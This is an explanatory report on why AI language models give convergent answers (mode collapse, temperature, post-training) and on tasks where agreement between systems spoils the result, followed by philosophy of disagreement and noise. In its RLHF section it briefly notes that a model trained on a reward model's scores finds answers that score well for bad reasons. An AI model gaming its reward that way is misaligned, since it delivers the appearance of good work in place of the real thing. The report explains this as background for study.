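# Tasks in Which Agreement Between AI Systems Is a Failure

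## What convergence is and how a language model comes to an answer

Convergence in AI systems means giving the same or nearly the same answer where several were possible. This is desirable for most questions, such as the boiling point of water, where users want the same right answer every time and from every system. In some tasks, however, it is a fault. A crowd of forecasters does well partly because its members make different errors. An editor asks for a second review in the hope of learning about problems the first reviewer missed. A question of manners or morals may have several answers that thoughtful people would defend, so a system that always gives the same one misleads users about the others.

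Most of the systems discussed in this report are language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece.

### One prompt, many answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave the prompt "Name a tree." to 105 language models from more than twenty developers. Each model received it up to eight times, always in a fresh conversation and with an instruction to reply in one word. Oak made up 95% of the answers, although hundreds of familiar trees would have been valid.

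That figure combines within-model convergence, in which one model repeats its answer when asked the same question many times, with between-model convergence, in which separately built models give the same answer. A model that answers oak eight times out of eight shows only the first kind. A pooled share of 95% requires both, since nearly every model must answer oak nearly every time.

A model can give the same answer every time and still differ from other models. When asked for a cheese, the models as a group favour cheddar, but Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, answered gouda in all eight runs. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. The favourites of five other model families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Someone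 who asked each of the six models once would probably see a spread of numbers and miss the repetition, which would be obvious after asking any one of them fifty times.

Variety within a model's answers doesn't guarantee variety between models either. When models in Parikh's census didn't give the most common answer, they tended to give the same alternative. Of the condiments named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.

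The third level is convergence among users, which is the sameness that remains in people's ideas, wording or decisions after they have responded to their assistants' suggestions. If a thousand users each ask an assistant for a tree to put in a poem, some will take the oak, some will ask again, and some will look out of the window and write about the rowan. Convergence among users depends on the other two levels but does not follow automatically from them. Within-model convergence gives everyone who uses one model the same suggestion. Between-model convergence makes trying a different assistant less useful. On the census evidence, Parikh writes, a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution". Earlier research that Parikh cites suggests that the sameness reaches finished work. Writers with help from GPT-4 produced stories that were better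 but more alike, and people who used a model to come up with ideas became more alike without noticing it.

People also converge, so the models' percentages need a human comparison. Psychologists have long collected the first examples that come to people's minds for a category, and in one such collection 31% of people named oak first. Across the 20 categories that the census shares with that collection, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. One exception was the country category, where 66% of the people named their own, the United States, which the models gave twice in 820 answers. The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates of around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, while each model gave a single word. Still, it is hard to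 attribute a gap this large to the difference in procedure.

Longer answers lack a human comparison, and this has already caused a dispute. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted by similarity of meaning, the answers seemed to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models and used another language model to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. An answer could compare time to more than one thing, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

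| Time compared to | Share of 750 answers |
|---|---|
| a river | 80.5% |
| a sculptor | 18.4% |
| a pickpocket | 16.4% |
| a weaver | 13.6% |
| fire | 6.0% |
| currency | 4.1% |
| a train | 4.1% |

One metaphor, the river, dominates, and many others each appear rarely. In a set of answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared, the river's share was even higher, at 90.2%, and weaving made up 3.3%. So the description of two groups is wrong, but the answers are still concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues add two cautions that seem right. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, so a thousand people might well produce a great many rivers too. Nobody has yet collected a matched set of human answers, so while it is well documented that models converge more than people do on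 one-word choices, it is uncertain whether they do on metaphors.

### How a model arrives at one answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. The model therefore has a probability for every possible answer before any text appears, and drawing one of those answers is called sampling.

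Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Close to 0, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Above 1, the probabilities become more even, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often.

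A model can have ten good answers to a question and almost always give the same one. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of 200 calls. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the other nine numbers share the remaining 3% equally and that no other answer is possible.

| | An even choice | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
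| Probability of 7 | 10% | 97% | 65% |
| Probability of each other number | 10% | 0.33% | 3.8% |
| Chance that ten calls all give 7 | 1 in 10 billion | 74% | 1.4% |

At temperature 1, the model can still produce any of the ten numbers, but a user who calls it ten times will most likely see only 7. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few answers although others are as good.

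Several kinds of test show that the missing answers are available to the model. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time, one choice per call, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked for the whole distribution in a single call, it gave 70 and 30. In tests on simple questions in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a single answer covered about 6% of the valid answers, while a list of up to ten from GPT-4o covered 48% and a list of up to fifty about 90%. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the token probabilities when a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had to name a random US state. The model ranked the tokens that lead to real states above all others, but put most of the probability on a few of them.

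If the alternatives are there, raising the temperature looks like the obvious cure. In the table it helps a good deal. Real models resist it for two reasons, and the first is the size of the gap. In the table, 7 is about 290 times as likely as any other number. On some of the tasks that Jang and colleagues set, the leading option was more than a million times as likely as the next. To turn odds like that into 70 to 30 would take a temperature of nearly 17, and the interface they used stops at 2. (Many models ignore the setting anyway. When Parikh requested temperature 0, the answers from 47 of the 105 models stayed as varied as before.)

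The second reason is that flattening the probabilities raises bad tokens along with good ones, and there are a great many bad tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show that the two are thoroughly mixed in the ranking. In one test, the model was writing a very short story and had just produced the word "In". The 201st most likely next token led to a story set in Obsidian City, which an automatic judge gave full marks. The 208th led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." The 35,007th led to another story with full marks, about Darth Vader's castle, so no cut-off by rank can keep the good openings and drop the bad ones.

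The losses also build up over the length of an answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealised model whose probabilities fall off geometrically with rank. If lowering the temperature is the only way to keep such a model almost entirely free of invalid answers, the share of valid answers it effectively uses at least halves at each point where it has a real choice. After ten such points, less than a thousandth is left. Actual models only approximate this, but the measured trade-off did worsen as sequences got longer.

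### Where the probabilities come from

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no tendency to be helpful in particular. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful and well behaved. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

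A common next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people preferred in comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set out an early version for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It has four steps:

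1. The model generates several answers to each of a large number of prompts.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer.
3. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a score, and its training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the other.
4. The first model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians who devised the measure) charges the model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of the starting model.

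*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training needs far more verdicts than developers could afford to collect from people, so a reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons and supplies the rest. The penalty is needed because the reward model only imitates human judgment. Without the penalty, a language model trained to maximise the reward model's scores will find answers that score well for bad reasons.

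The starting model in step 4 is usually one that has already been through instruction tuning, rather than the base model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The penalty therefore keeps the model close to the range of answers that remained after that tuning, and does not restore variety already lost.

Post-training as a whole can change the probabilities drastically. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that small open models give to each number when asked for a random one, rather than estimating it from samples. If every number from 1 to 30 were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.033. The base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 0.031, and the post-trained version gave it 0.9996. All 15 pairs of base and post-trained models moved away from an even spread, though by very different amounts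 and towards different numbers. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 the highest probability, for example, but its post-trained version almost always gives 15. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, whose developers do not publish such probabilities, but larger and newer models still seem to favour particular answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 keeps returning Valparaíso in Chile when asked for a random city in the world.

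### Why ordinary tests miss it

Most tests of AI systems have a person or a program grade each answer to a prompt separately, then average the grades. When the prompt asks for a tree, "oak" passes even the eight-hundredth time it appears, and 105 models that all answer "oak" get the same mark as 105 models that each name a different tree. Convergence is a relation between answers, so an average of individual grades cannot detect it. Such a test can even favour convergence. If graders slightly prefer the river metaphor to the others, the model that gives it every time gets the highest average.

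*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for cases in which a measurement reads the same whether or not a system is failing. One example, taken from another researcher's study of deployed AI agents, is a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its output fell to less than a sixth of its original level. This is a single case reported second-hand, but the result is unsurprising when a test looks only at single answers. The paper also distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that go unseen because nobody installed the right check. Convergence on simple choices is the second kind, because anyone can put the same question to a model fifty times, put it to several models, and compare the results. Comparing essays or research ideas is harder because someone has to decide when two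 differently worded answers are equivalent.

Much of the agreement such a check finds will be harmless. For example, models don't need to name a wider variety of trees. The important questions are which tasks suffer when answers agree, how badly they suffer, what in the making of these models causes the agreement, and what developers and users can do about it without replacing good answers with random ones.

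## Four reasons why agreement can spoil a task

Agreement spoils a task when someone needs more than one answer and the extra ones add nothing. People need several answers for four different reasons. Distinguishing these reasons matters because a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

Error cancellation applies when a user combines several judges' answers into one. Suppose three judges each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right. If they err independently, a majority vote gets 78% right, because it fails only when at least two judges are wrong on the same question. If they always agree, the vote gets 70% right and the second and third judges add nothing. AI forecasters come close to always agreeing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors that rise and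 fall together perfectly.

Agreement reduces coverage, which matters when the goal is to collect everything that several judges notice. Two reviewers who each spot half the faults in a scientific paper will together spot three quarters of them if their findings are independent, but only half if they spot the same ones. An editor passes a fault on to the author even if only one reviewer in five noticed it, whereas a vote would discard it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Criticisms from two AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

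Representation matters when people reasonably disagree and the answer should reflect that. Suppose users ask whether to take in a parent who can no longer live alone. An assistant that always recommends taking the parent in, or always recommends a care home, treats an open question as settled. It ignores what *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls the "legitimate diversity of human judgments". The harm comes from agreeing on a view. Identical wording can be a sign of that agreement, but an answer that sets out the main positions fairly can go to every user word for word without harm.

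Variety across users matters when each answer is good on its own but their similarity makes the collection worse. One college application essay about a grandmother's kitchen may be charming. An admissions officer who reads forty of them in a week will find them less so, and the applicants can't see the problem because each sees only their own essay. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews research in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the collection as essays by GPT-4 did.

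### The argument in three premises

All four reasons feed the same argument:

1. The value of the task depends on the outputs taken together.
2. Convergence lowers that value.
3. No gain in the quality of the individual outputs makes up for the loss.

If all three premises hold, converging systems make the task go worse even while each answer improves. None of them holds everywhere.

How people use the outputs determines whether the value of each one depends on the others. Someone who asks for a wedding toast uses it once, in front of guests who have not heard the assistant's other toasts. A company that prints books of toasts needs them to differ. Both might type the same request, so a system often cannot tell from the prompt whether agreement will matter.

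Convergence can also leave the combined value unchanged. Critics of algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone making a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm, fear that it will shut some job applicants out of every firm at once. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. A firm that loses its first choice to a rival moves down its list, so about as many people end up without work as before. Film awards are different, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research on 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play and narrowed the range of openings. Whether that is a loss overall is unclear, since players may think the improvement is worth the reduced variety and spectators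 may disagree.

Hedden and Raghavan do find a loss in learning. When everyone picks whichever of two options has the better record so far, and all share one record, a run of bad luck at the start may make people stop trying the better option for good. If separate groups keep separate records, at least one group is more likely to keep trying that option and learn that it is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, given enough time, people identify the better option more often with separate records. Real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately experimenting, for example by showing some search results they expect to be slightly worse.

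### Can better answers make up for sameness?

The claim that quality cannot compensate is the weakest of the three. One judge who is right 80% of the time is more accurate than the independent trio above, and a perfect judge would make a second opinion about a fact unnecessary. Similarly, one reviewer who finds 80% of the faults finds more than the pair does.

Experiments with language models go both ways. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, had one model merge six answers into a single better one, then scored the result by how often a GPT-4-based judge preferred it to a reference answer. With answers from six different models, the merged version won 59.1% of the time. With six answers from the strongest of those models, it won 65.7%. The strongest model won 53.1% on its own and the weakest 25.4%, so mixing meant letting in a lot of bad material. (All these models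 are now old.)

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing models worked best in a group of five forecasting models whose individual scores were within a few points of each other. The study tested all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts per question among the models, using 113 tournament questions. The best team used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could stand in for the other. With so few questions and no error bars, the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact point differences.

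A gap in skill probably explains the difference between these two results. Variety helps when judges are about equally good, but it hurts when it means recruiting poor ones. The same seems to be true of human forecasters. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke University's business school, the best strategy when judges can be ranked by past performance is to average only the top ones. A well-known theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often cited as proof that diversity trumps ability, does not refute this. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) keeps the theorem's framework, replaces its assumptions with ones it defends as at least as plausible, and derives the opposite conclusion.

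Sharing a slightly more accurate judge, however, can leave everyone worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a model in which two firms each hire one person, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the runner-up on the shared list. A separate, equally accurate list would often have given it a different first choice, and that person would on average be better than the shared list's runner-up. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, that there is always some algorithm more accurate than the staff that each firm does better to use whatever the other does, even though the two hires are worse on average when both firms use it than when both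 rely on their staff.

A perfect algorithm would find the two best applicants, so the trap exists only for algorithms that are better but not by enough. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare.

Hedden and Raghavan raise a more ambitious objection, that one shared system could pool everything the separate judges know. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates. Firms that shared a single estimate of each candidate did worst, firms with separate estimates did better, and firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did slightly better still. They are right, but this defence of uniformity still depends on disagreement within the system, because somebody has to produce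 the many independent estimates that make the average good. Hedden and Raghavan concede that asking every hiring manager might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm.

For variety across users, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, express the trade-off as a formula. A creator gains by using a model if the private benefit exceeds this cost:

cost = γ(1 − e^(−XΔ))

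Here γ is the value of being distinctive in that task, and X is the number of other people using the same model. Δ is the extra similarity between two of the model's ideas, compared with two ideas from unaided people. If Δ = 0.01, a creator loses about 10% of the value of being distinctive with ten other users, 63% with a hundred, and nearly all of it with a thousand. The loss can never exceed γ, so a large enough benefit always outweighs it. For a plumber writing a payment reminder, γ is about zero, so any benefit is enough to justify using the model. The formula doesn't include the creator's effect on others, though each new user also makes everyone else's ideas less distinctive.

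When the task is to represent a range of views, a higher-quality answer can't make up for a lack of diversity. Even the most eloquent case for the care home doesn't show that other families decide differently and have their reasons. A better answer helps only if it is better because it includes those other views, in which case it has supplied the missing diversity.

So the premise about quality is false as it stands. A defensible version is that gains in quality make up for convergence only above a threshold that depends on the task. Checking whether a system has passed that threshold is difficult because quality and convergence tend to increase together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

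### Eight kinds of task

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into eight categories, roughly from those whose answers anyone can check to those whose answers nobody can. For each category, it names the kind of difference between answers a user would find meaningful.

| Kind of task | Example | Variation it calls for |
|---|---|---|
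| One verifiable answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Many verifiable answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Different correct answers |
| Random generation | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | Different pseudo-random options |
| Problem with a verifiable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Different methods, same result |
| Problem or design with many partly verifiable solutions | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy use. | Different solution strategies |
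| Encyclopaedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Different creative elements, such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Different views |

Jain and colleagues study one model answering the same prompt repeatedly, and the table is a good guide for that. The four reasons depend on what happens to the answers afterwards, so they don't line up with the table's categories.

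Forecasting is the clearest case. One question in Aitchison and colleagues' test set was whether Discord, the chat company, would announce before July 2025 that it planned to sell shares to the public. The question has one verifiable answer (Discord did not), so it belongs in the top row of the table, which covers tasks where answers should not vary. But in May 2025 nobody could look the answer up, and the most accurate forecasts came from combining models that made different errors. Disagreement about such a question is useful only until the outcome is known.

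The table has no separate row for peer review. An editor who requests criticism of a paper hopes for a longer list of real faults, although the request looks like one for opinions. Elsewhere, none of the four reasons supports the variety listed in the table. Someone who needs a single example of a Spanish-speaking country can't reasonably complain if it is always Mexico. Several ways of counting the nine divisors of 196 will help a pupil who did not follow the first method, but an engineer would find them clutter.

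### Contrasts and hard cases

Error cancellation matters even in arithmetic, where every system should give the same answer, if the systems are unreliable and a user takes the most common answer from several. Suppose five systems are asked for 17 times 24, and two correctly answer 408. The user gets the right answer if the other three answer 398, 406 and 418, but not if those three make the same mistake.

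From the patient's side, a drug dose resembles the answer to an arithmetic problem, because only one dose goes into the drip. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) described three patients with failing kidneys to the free versions of six chatbots in the summer of 2025 and asked for antibiotic doses. When an investigator repeated a prompt to the same chatbot, the recommended daily dose varied by between 0% and 1,000%. At 1,000%, the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. The patient had not changed, so nothing justified the difference. Experts also differ over such doses and often recommend a range, which is a reason for a chatbot to state the range in every answer rather than pick a new number on each call.

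Other medical decisions have no single correct answer. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) tested models on hospital decisions of this kind, such as whether to give blood to a patient whose haemoglobin is borderline. Two good doctors may disagree about this, and the patient may want to hear from both.

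Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes research that treats differences between judges as a flaw to eliminate, and on that view AI does well. In the experiment behind *Judge AI* (2026), GPT consistently followed the relevant precedent and, unlike human judges, was not affected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), questions whether this is a virtue. Law students also followed the rules more closely than professional judges did, so perhaps good judging sometimes means bending a rule to avoid an injustice. *Judge AI* suggests that AI judges may suit only disputes in which rules apply mechanically and society accepts that. Two defendants in the same position should get the same ruling, but the members of an appeal panel should still think separately before they settle on it, because a mistake applied uniformly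 affects every defendant.

Rolling a die requires variation, but two people who roll different numbers are not disagreeing. Models are bad at this kind of variation too, and choose some numbers too often when asked for random ones. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) told models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The models failed to do so, and a candidate who notices the pattern can gain an advantage. None of the four reasons is needed to explain this failure, and the remedy is a random-number generator rather than a more varied panel of experts.

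The case for representing different views does not extend to settled facts. Some people believe that vaccines cause autism. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example of a chatbot reply that calls the science "complex and still debated", which would lead a reader to think that researchers are split. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) classes this as false balance and traces it to the journalistic habit of presenting both sides, which suits opinions but misleads when one side is verifiably wrong. Every system should give the same answer, that vaccines do not cause autism, though it can add that some people believe they do and explain why.

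Models may be less prone to false balance than feared. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined three models, and none shifted to false balance when users voiced scepticism about science. One, Llama, roughly tripled its use of language asserting the consensus. False balance is more likely to come from a well-meant instruction to be diverse that is applied to every question.

A moral question with near consensus is harder. Suppose that a murderer comes to the door and asks where a friend is hiding. Almost everyone thinks it permissible to lie. Immanuel Kant argued that it is not, because the duty to be truthful allows no exceptions, even to bring about good consequences. Experiments can't refute this argument as they refuted the vaccine claim, and it belongs in any serious discussion of lying. But if 2% of people accepted it, a system that gave each view in proportion to its support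 would tell one frightened user in fifty to give up the friend. It would be better to tell every user to lie, and to add Kant's reasons if the user is a philosophy student. Past majorities have been confident and wrong, as they were about slavery, so reasoned dissent should stay easy to find, but giving it to a few users at random is a poor way to achieve that.

### A test for a new task

Faced with a new task, imagine collecting all the outputs, deleting every one except the best, and asking what has gone.

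- If nothing has gone, agreement is harmless and the most accurate system is the one to use.
- If a correction to somebody's error has gone, or a true finding that nobody else made, ask whether one much better judge would have supplied it. If no such judge exists, look for several of similar skill who go wrong in different places.
- If a view has gone, check whether it contradicts a settled fact. If it does not, and people can give reasons for it, put it back, preferably inside the answer that everyone receives.
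- If the remaining output is as good as ever but thousands of people are about to use it, estimate how much they would pay to be different from one another.
- If only a random draw has gone, use a random-number generator.

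## Principled disagreement, noise and error

A lost view is worth restoring only if there was a reason for holding it. People also differ because they misread a question, press the wrong button or judge the same thing differently at different times of day, and those differences aren't worth restoring.

Two judges have a principled disagreement when they give incompatible answers to the same question because their evidence, methods, assumptions or values differ, and each can support its answer with reasons. Judges whose answers differ only in wording do not disagree. An error is a judgment that the judge would retract after seeing the mistake. Noise is variation that no reason explains and that the judges would not defend.

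Suppose three annotators (people who label examples for training and testing AI systems) must mark comments on a football club's page as abusive or not. Below a video of a goal, a fan has written to the goalkeeper, "My nan would have saved that, you clown." Amir and Beth mark it as not abusive. Amir writes "banter" as a note and Beth writes "friendly teasing", so they differ only in wording. Carla marks it as abusive.

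Carla's label is an error if she pressed the wrong button and would change it as soon as she noticed. The difference is noise if she would approve the same comment an hour later and have no idea why she had objected. Her disagreement is principled if she objected because she knows the goalkeeper is fourteen, or because she believes that ridiculing a player in public is abuse even if the player laughs.

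Annotators can resolve a disagreement about evidence by talking. Once Carla mentions the goalkeeper's age, Amir and Beth may well change their labels. Their original label, "not abusive", was not an error, because it was sensible given what they knew. Annotators who disagree about whether public ridicule counts as abuse can still disagree however long they talk, because they apply different standards to the same facts.

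A stated reason is weak evidence that a disagreement is principled, especially from a language model, which can fluently defend any label a user asks it to. The evidence is stronger if the reason predicts other judgments. If Carla really objects to public ridicule, she should also flag the comment that calls the referee a donkey.

### What annotators' disagreements contain

Dataset builders long treated nearly all disagreement between annotators as error and kept only the majority label. In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) describes how later researchers sharpened the distinction between this variation and error. An annotation error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a technical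 fault. Label variation comes from real ambiguity in the task or differences between people. Clearer guidelines should reduce errors but can't, and shouldn't, remove the variation.

Much of the disagreement may be legitimate. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two collections of human preferences, the kind of data used to train reward models. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Some of the rest may be noise rather than principled disagreement, because a split into error and legitimate variation has no category for noise.

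One way to look for noise is to check whether a person repeatedly differs from others in the same way. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and who explained each choice. A classifier correctly identified the annotator from a single label and its explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96% when it averaged fifty annotations by the same person.

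The annotators differ persistently, since pure noise would have averaged away, but persistent differences need not be principled. Features of writing style, such as the length of the explanations, were enough on their own to identify the annotator half the time, and an annotator who consistently misreads the instructions would also differ persistently from the others. A dataset builder needs both the pattern and a reason that accounts for it.

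### The case against valuing disagreement

Some of the strongest objections to disagreement apply even to careful people who have reasons for their views. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people cannot hold different probabilities for an event if they have a common prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge. A common prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The result holds however much their information differs.

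For the proof, let P be the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's information divides P into pieces, and in every piece that person gives the event the same probability, q₁, because otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event within P is an average over the pieces, so it is also q₁. The same steps for the second person show that this probability is also q₂, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

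Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree, as Aumann shows with an abstract example that a four-sided die can illustrate. Rosa and Tom each estimate the probability that the die shows a 1 or a 4. Rosa learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Tom learns only whether it is a 4. The die shows 1, so Rosa's probability is 1/2 and Tom's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but they can still differ because these probabilities are not common knowledge. Tom cannot rule out a 3, and if the die showed 3, Rosa would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

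If Rosa and Tom announce their probabilities, they come to agree. Tom's "one third" makes it public that the die doesn't show 4. If it showed 3, Rosa would then lower her probability to zero. She repeats "one half" instead, so Tom rules out 3 and also moves to one half.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson write that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" (quoted in Econlib 2015), which leaves no room for honest people to differ knowingly. They add that this result needs strong assumptions. The most doubtful is the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people with identical information have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other do "disagree heartily", and thought this might count against Harsanyi, though it might only show that each suspects the other of biased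 reasoning. The theorem covers probabilities of events, so it applies to Carla's knowledge of the goalkeeper's age but not obviously to her standard for abuse.

Philosophers called conciliationists reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. In an example from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, five people split a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each owes $43 and a friend makes it $45. Both have done this many times, and when they differed each was right equally often. Christensen thinks that each should now give the two figures roughly equal credence. (A share of $450, more than the whole bill, would deserve no such respect.)

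Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a reductio to argue that you should give an equally good judge's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose the two of you watch a long series of horse races, and whenever you disagree about the winner you are 70% confident that you are right. After enough disagreements, you would be almost sure that you were the better judge without having learned who won any of the races, which is absurd.

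The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended a rival view, that whoever assessed the evidence correctly may stand firm. Christensen replies that the same reasoning would let someone with ordinary arithmetic skills stand firm against 17 arithmetic experts who all got a different answer, as long as that person happened to be right. This seems a good reply, because the people who disagree don't know which of them is right.

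The premises of conciliationism are harder to satisfy outside the restaurant case. The two people must have the same evidence and be equally reliable, and they must be able to establish this without relying on the disputed judgment. Elga concedes that people can rarely do so in political and moral disputes. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as equally reliable about abortion and need not revise her own view. Conciliationists therefore don't have to suspend judgment on everything controversial, but their view lets people discount others' opinions for disagreeing with their own.

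The view also applies to itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many able philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that he suspected he was a bit more confident in it than it permits.

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, raises a more practical objection. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so a customer's price depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file. Average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, so reducing noise improves accuracy even when the judges are biased as a group.

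This argument applies only where there is a correct value, and it is strongest when a single judge decides each case. Both conditions hold for the chatbots that gave different antibiotic doses for the same patient. Averaging the answers of four independent judges halves the scatter, and Kahneman and his co-authors recommend such averaging. Their definition of "noise" is also broader than the one above because it includes stable differences between judges. A judge who always sentences harshly may have a considered view of deterrence. Under the narrower definition that is principled disagreement, but a defendant assigned to that judge by chance still has a fair complaint.

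### Why reasonable people may go on disagreeing

John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), explained lasting disagreement by what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is complex and conflicting, concepts are vague at the edges, and people who agree on which considerations matter weigh them differently, partly because of their whole life experience. If Rawls is right about the role of life experience, two people can talk for a week and still not share all their evidence, because neither can fully convey that experience to the other. His explanation suits disagreements about religion and ethics, but almost none of these burdens apply to a disagreement about a restaurant bill.

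Permissivists deny that a body of evidence always supports just one degree of belief. Christensen gives a good example in their favor before arguing against it. Two doctors have examined the same patient and discussed everything. Theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the data slightly better. One doctor cares more about simplicity and is 65% confident in A, while the other cares more about fit and is 35% confident in it. Simplicity and fit are both respectable reasons, and it is hard to name a single correct way to weigh them against each other.

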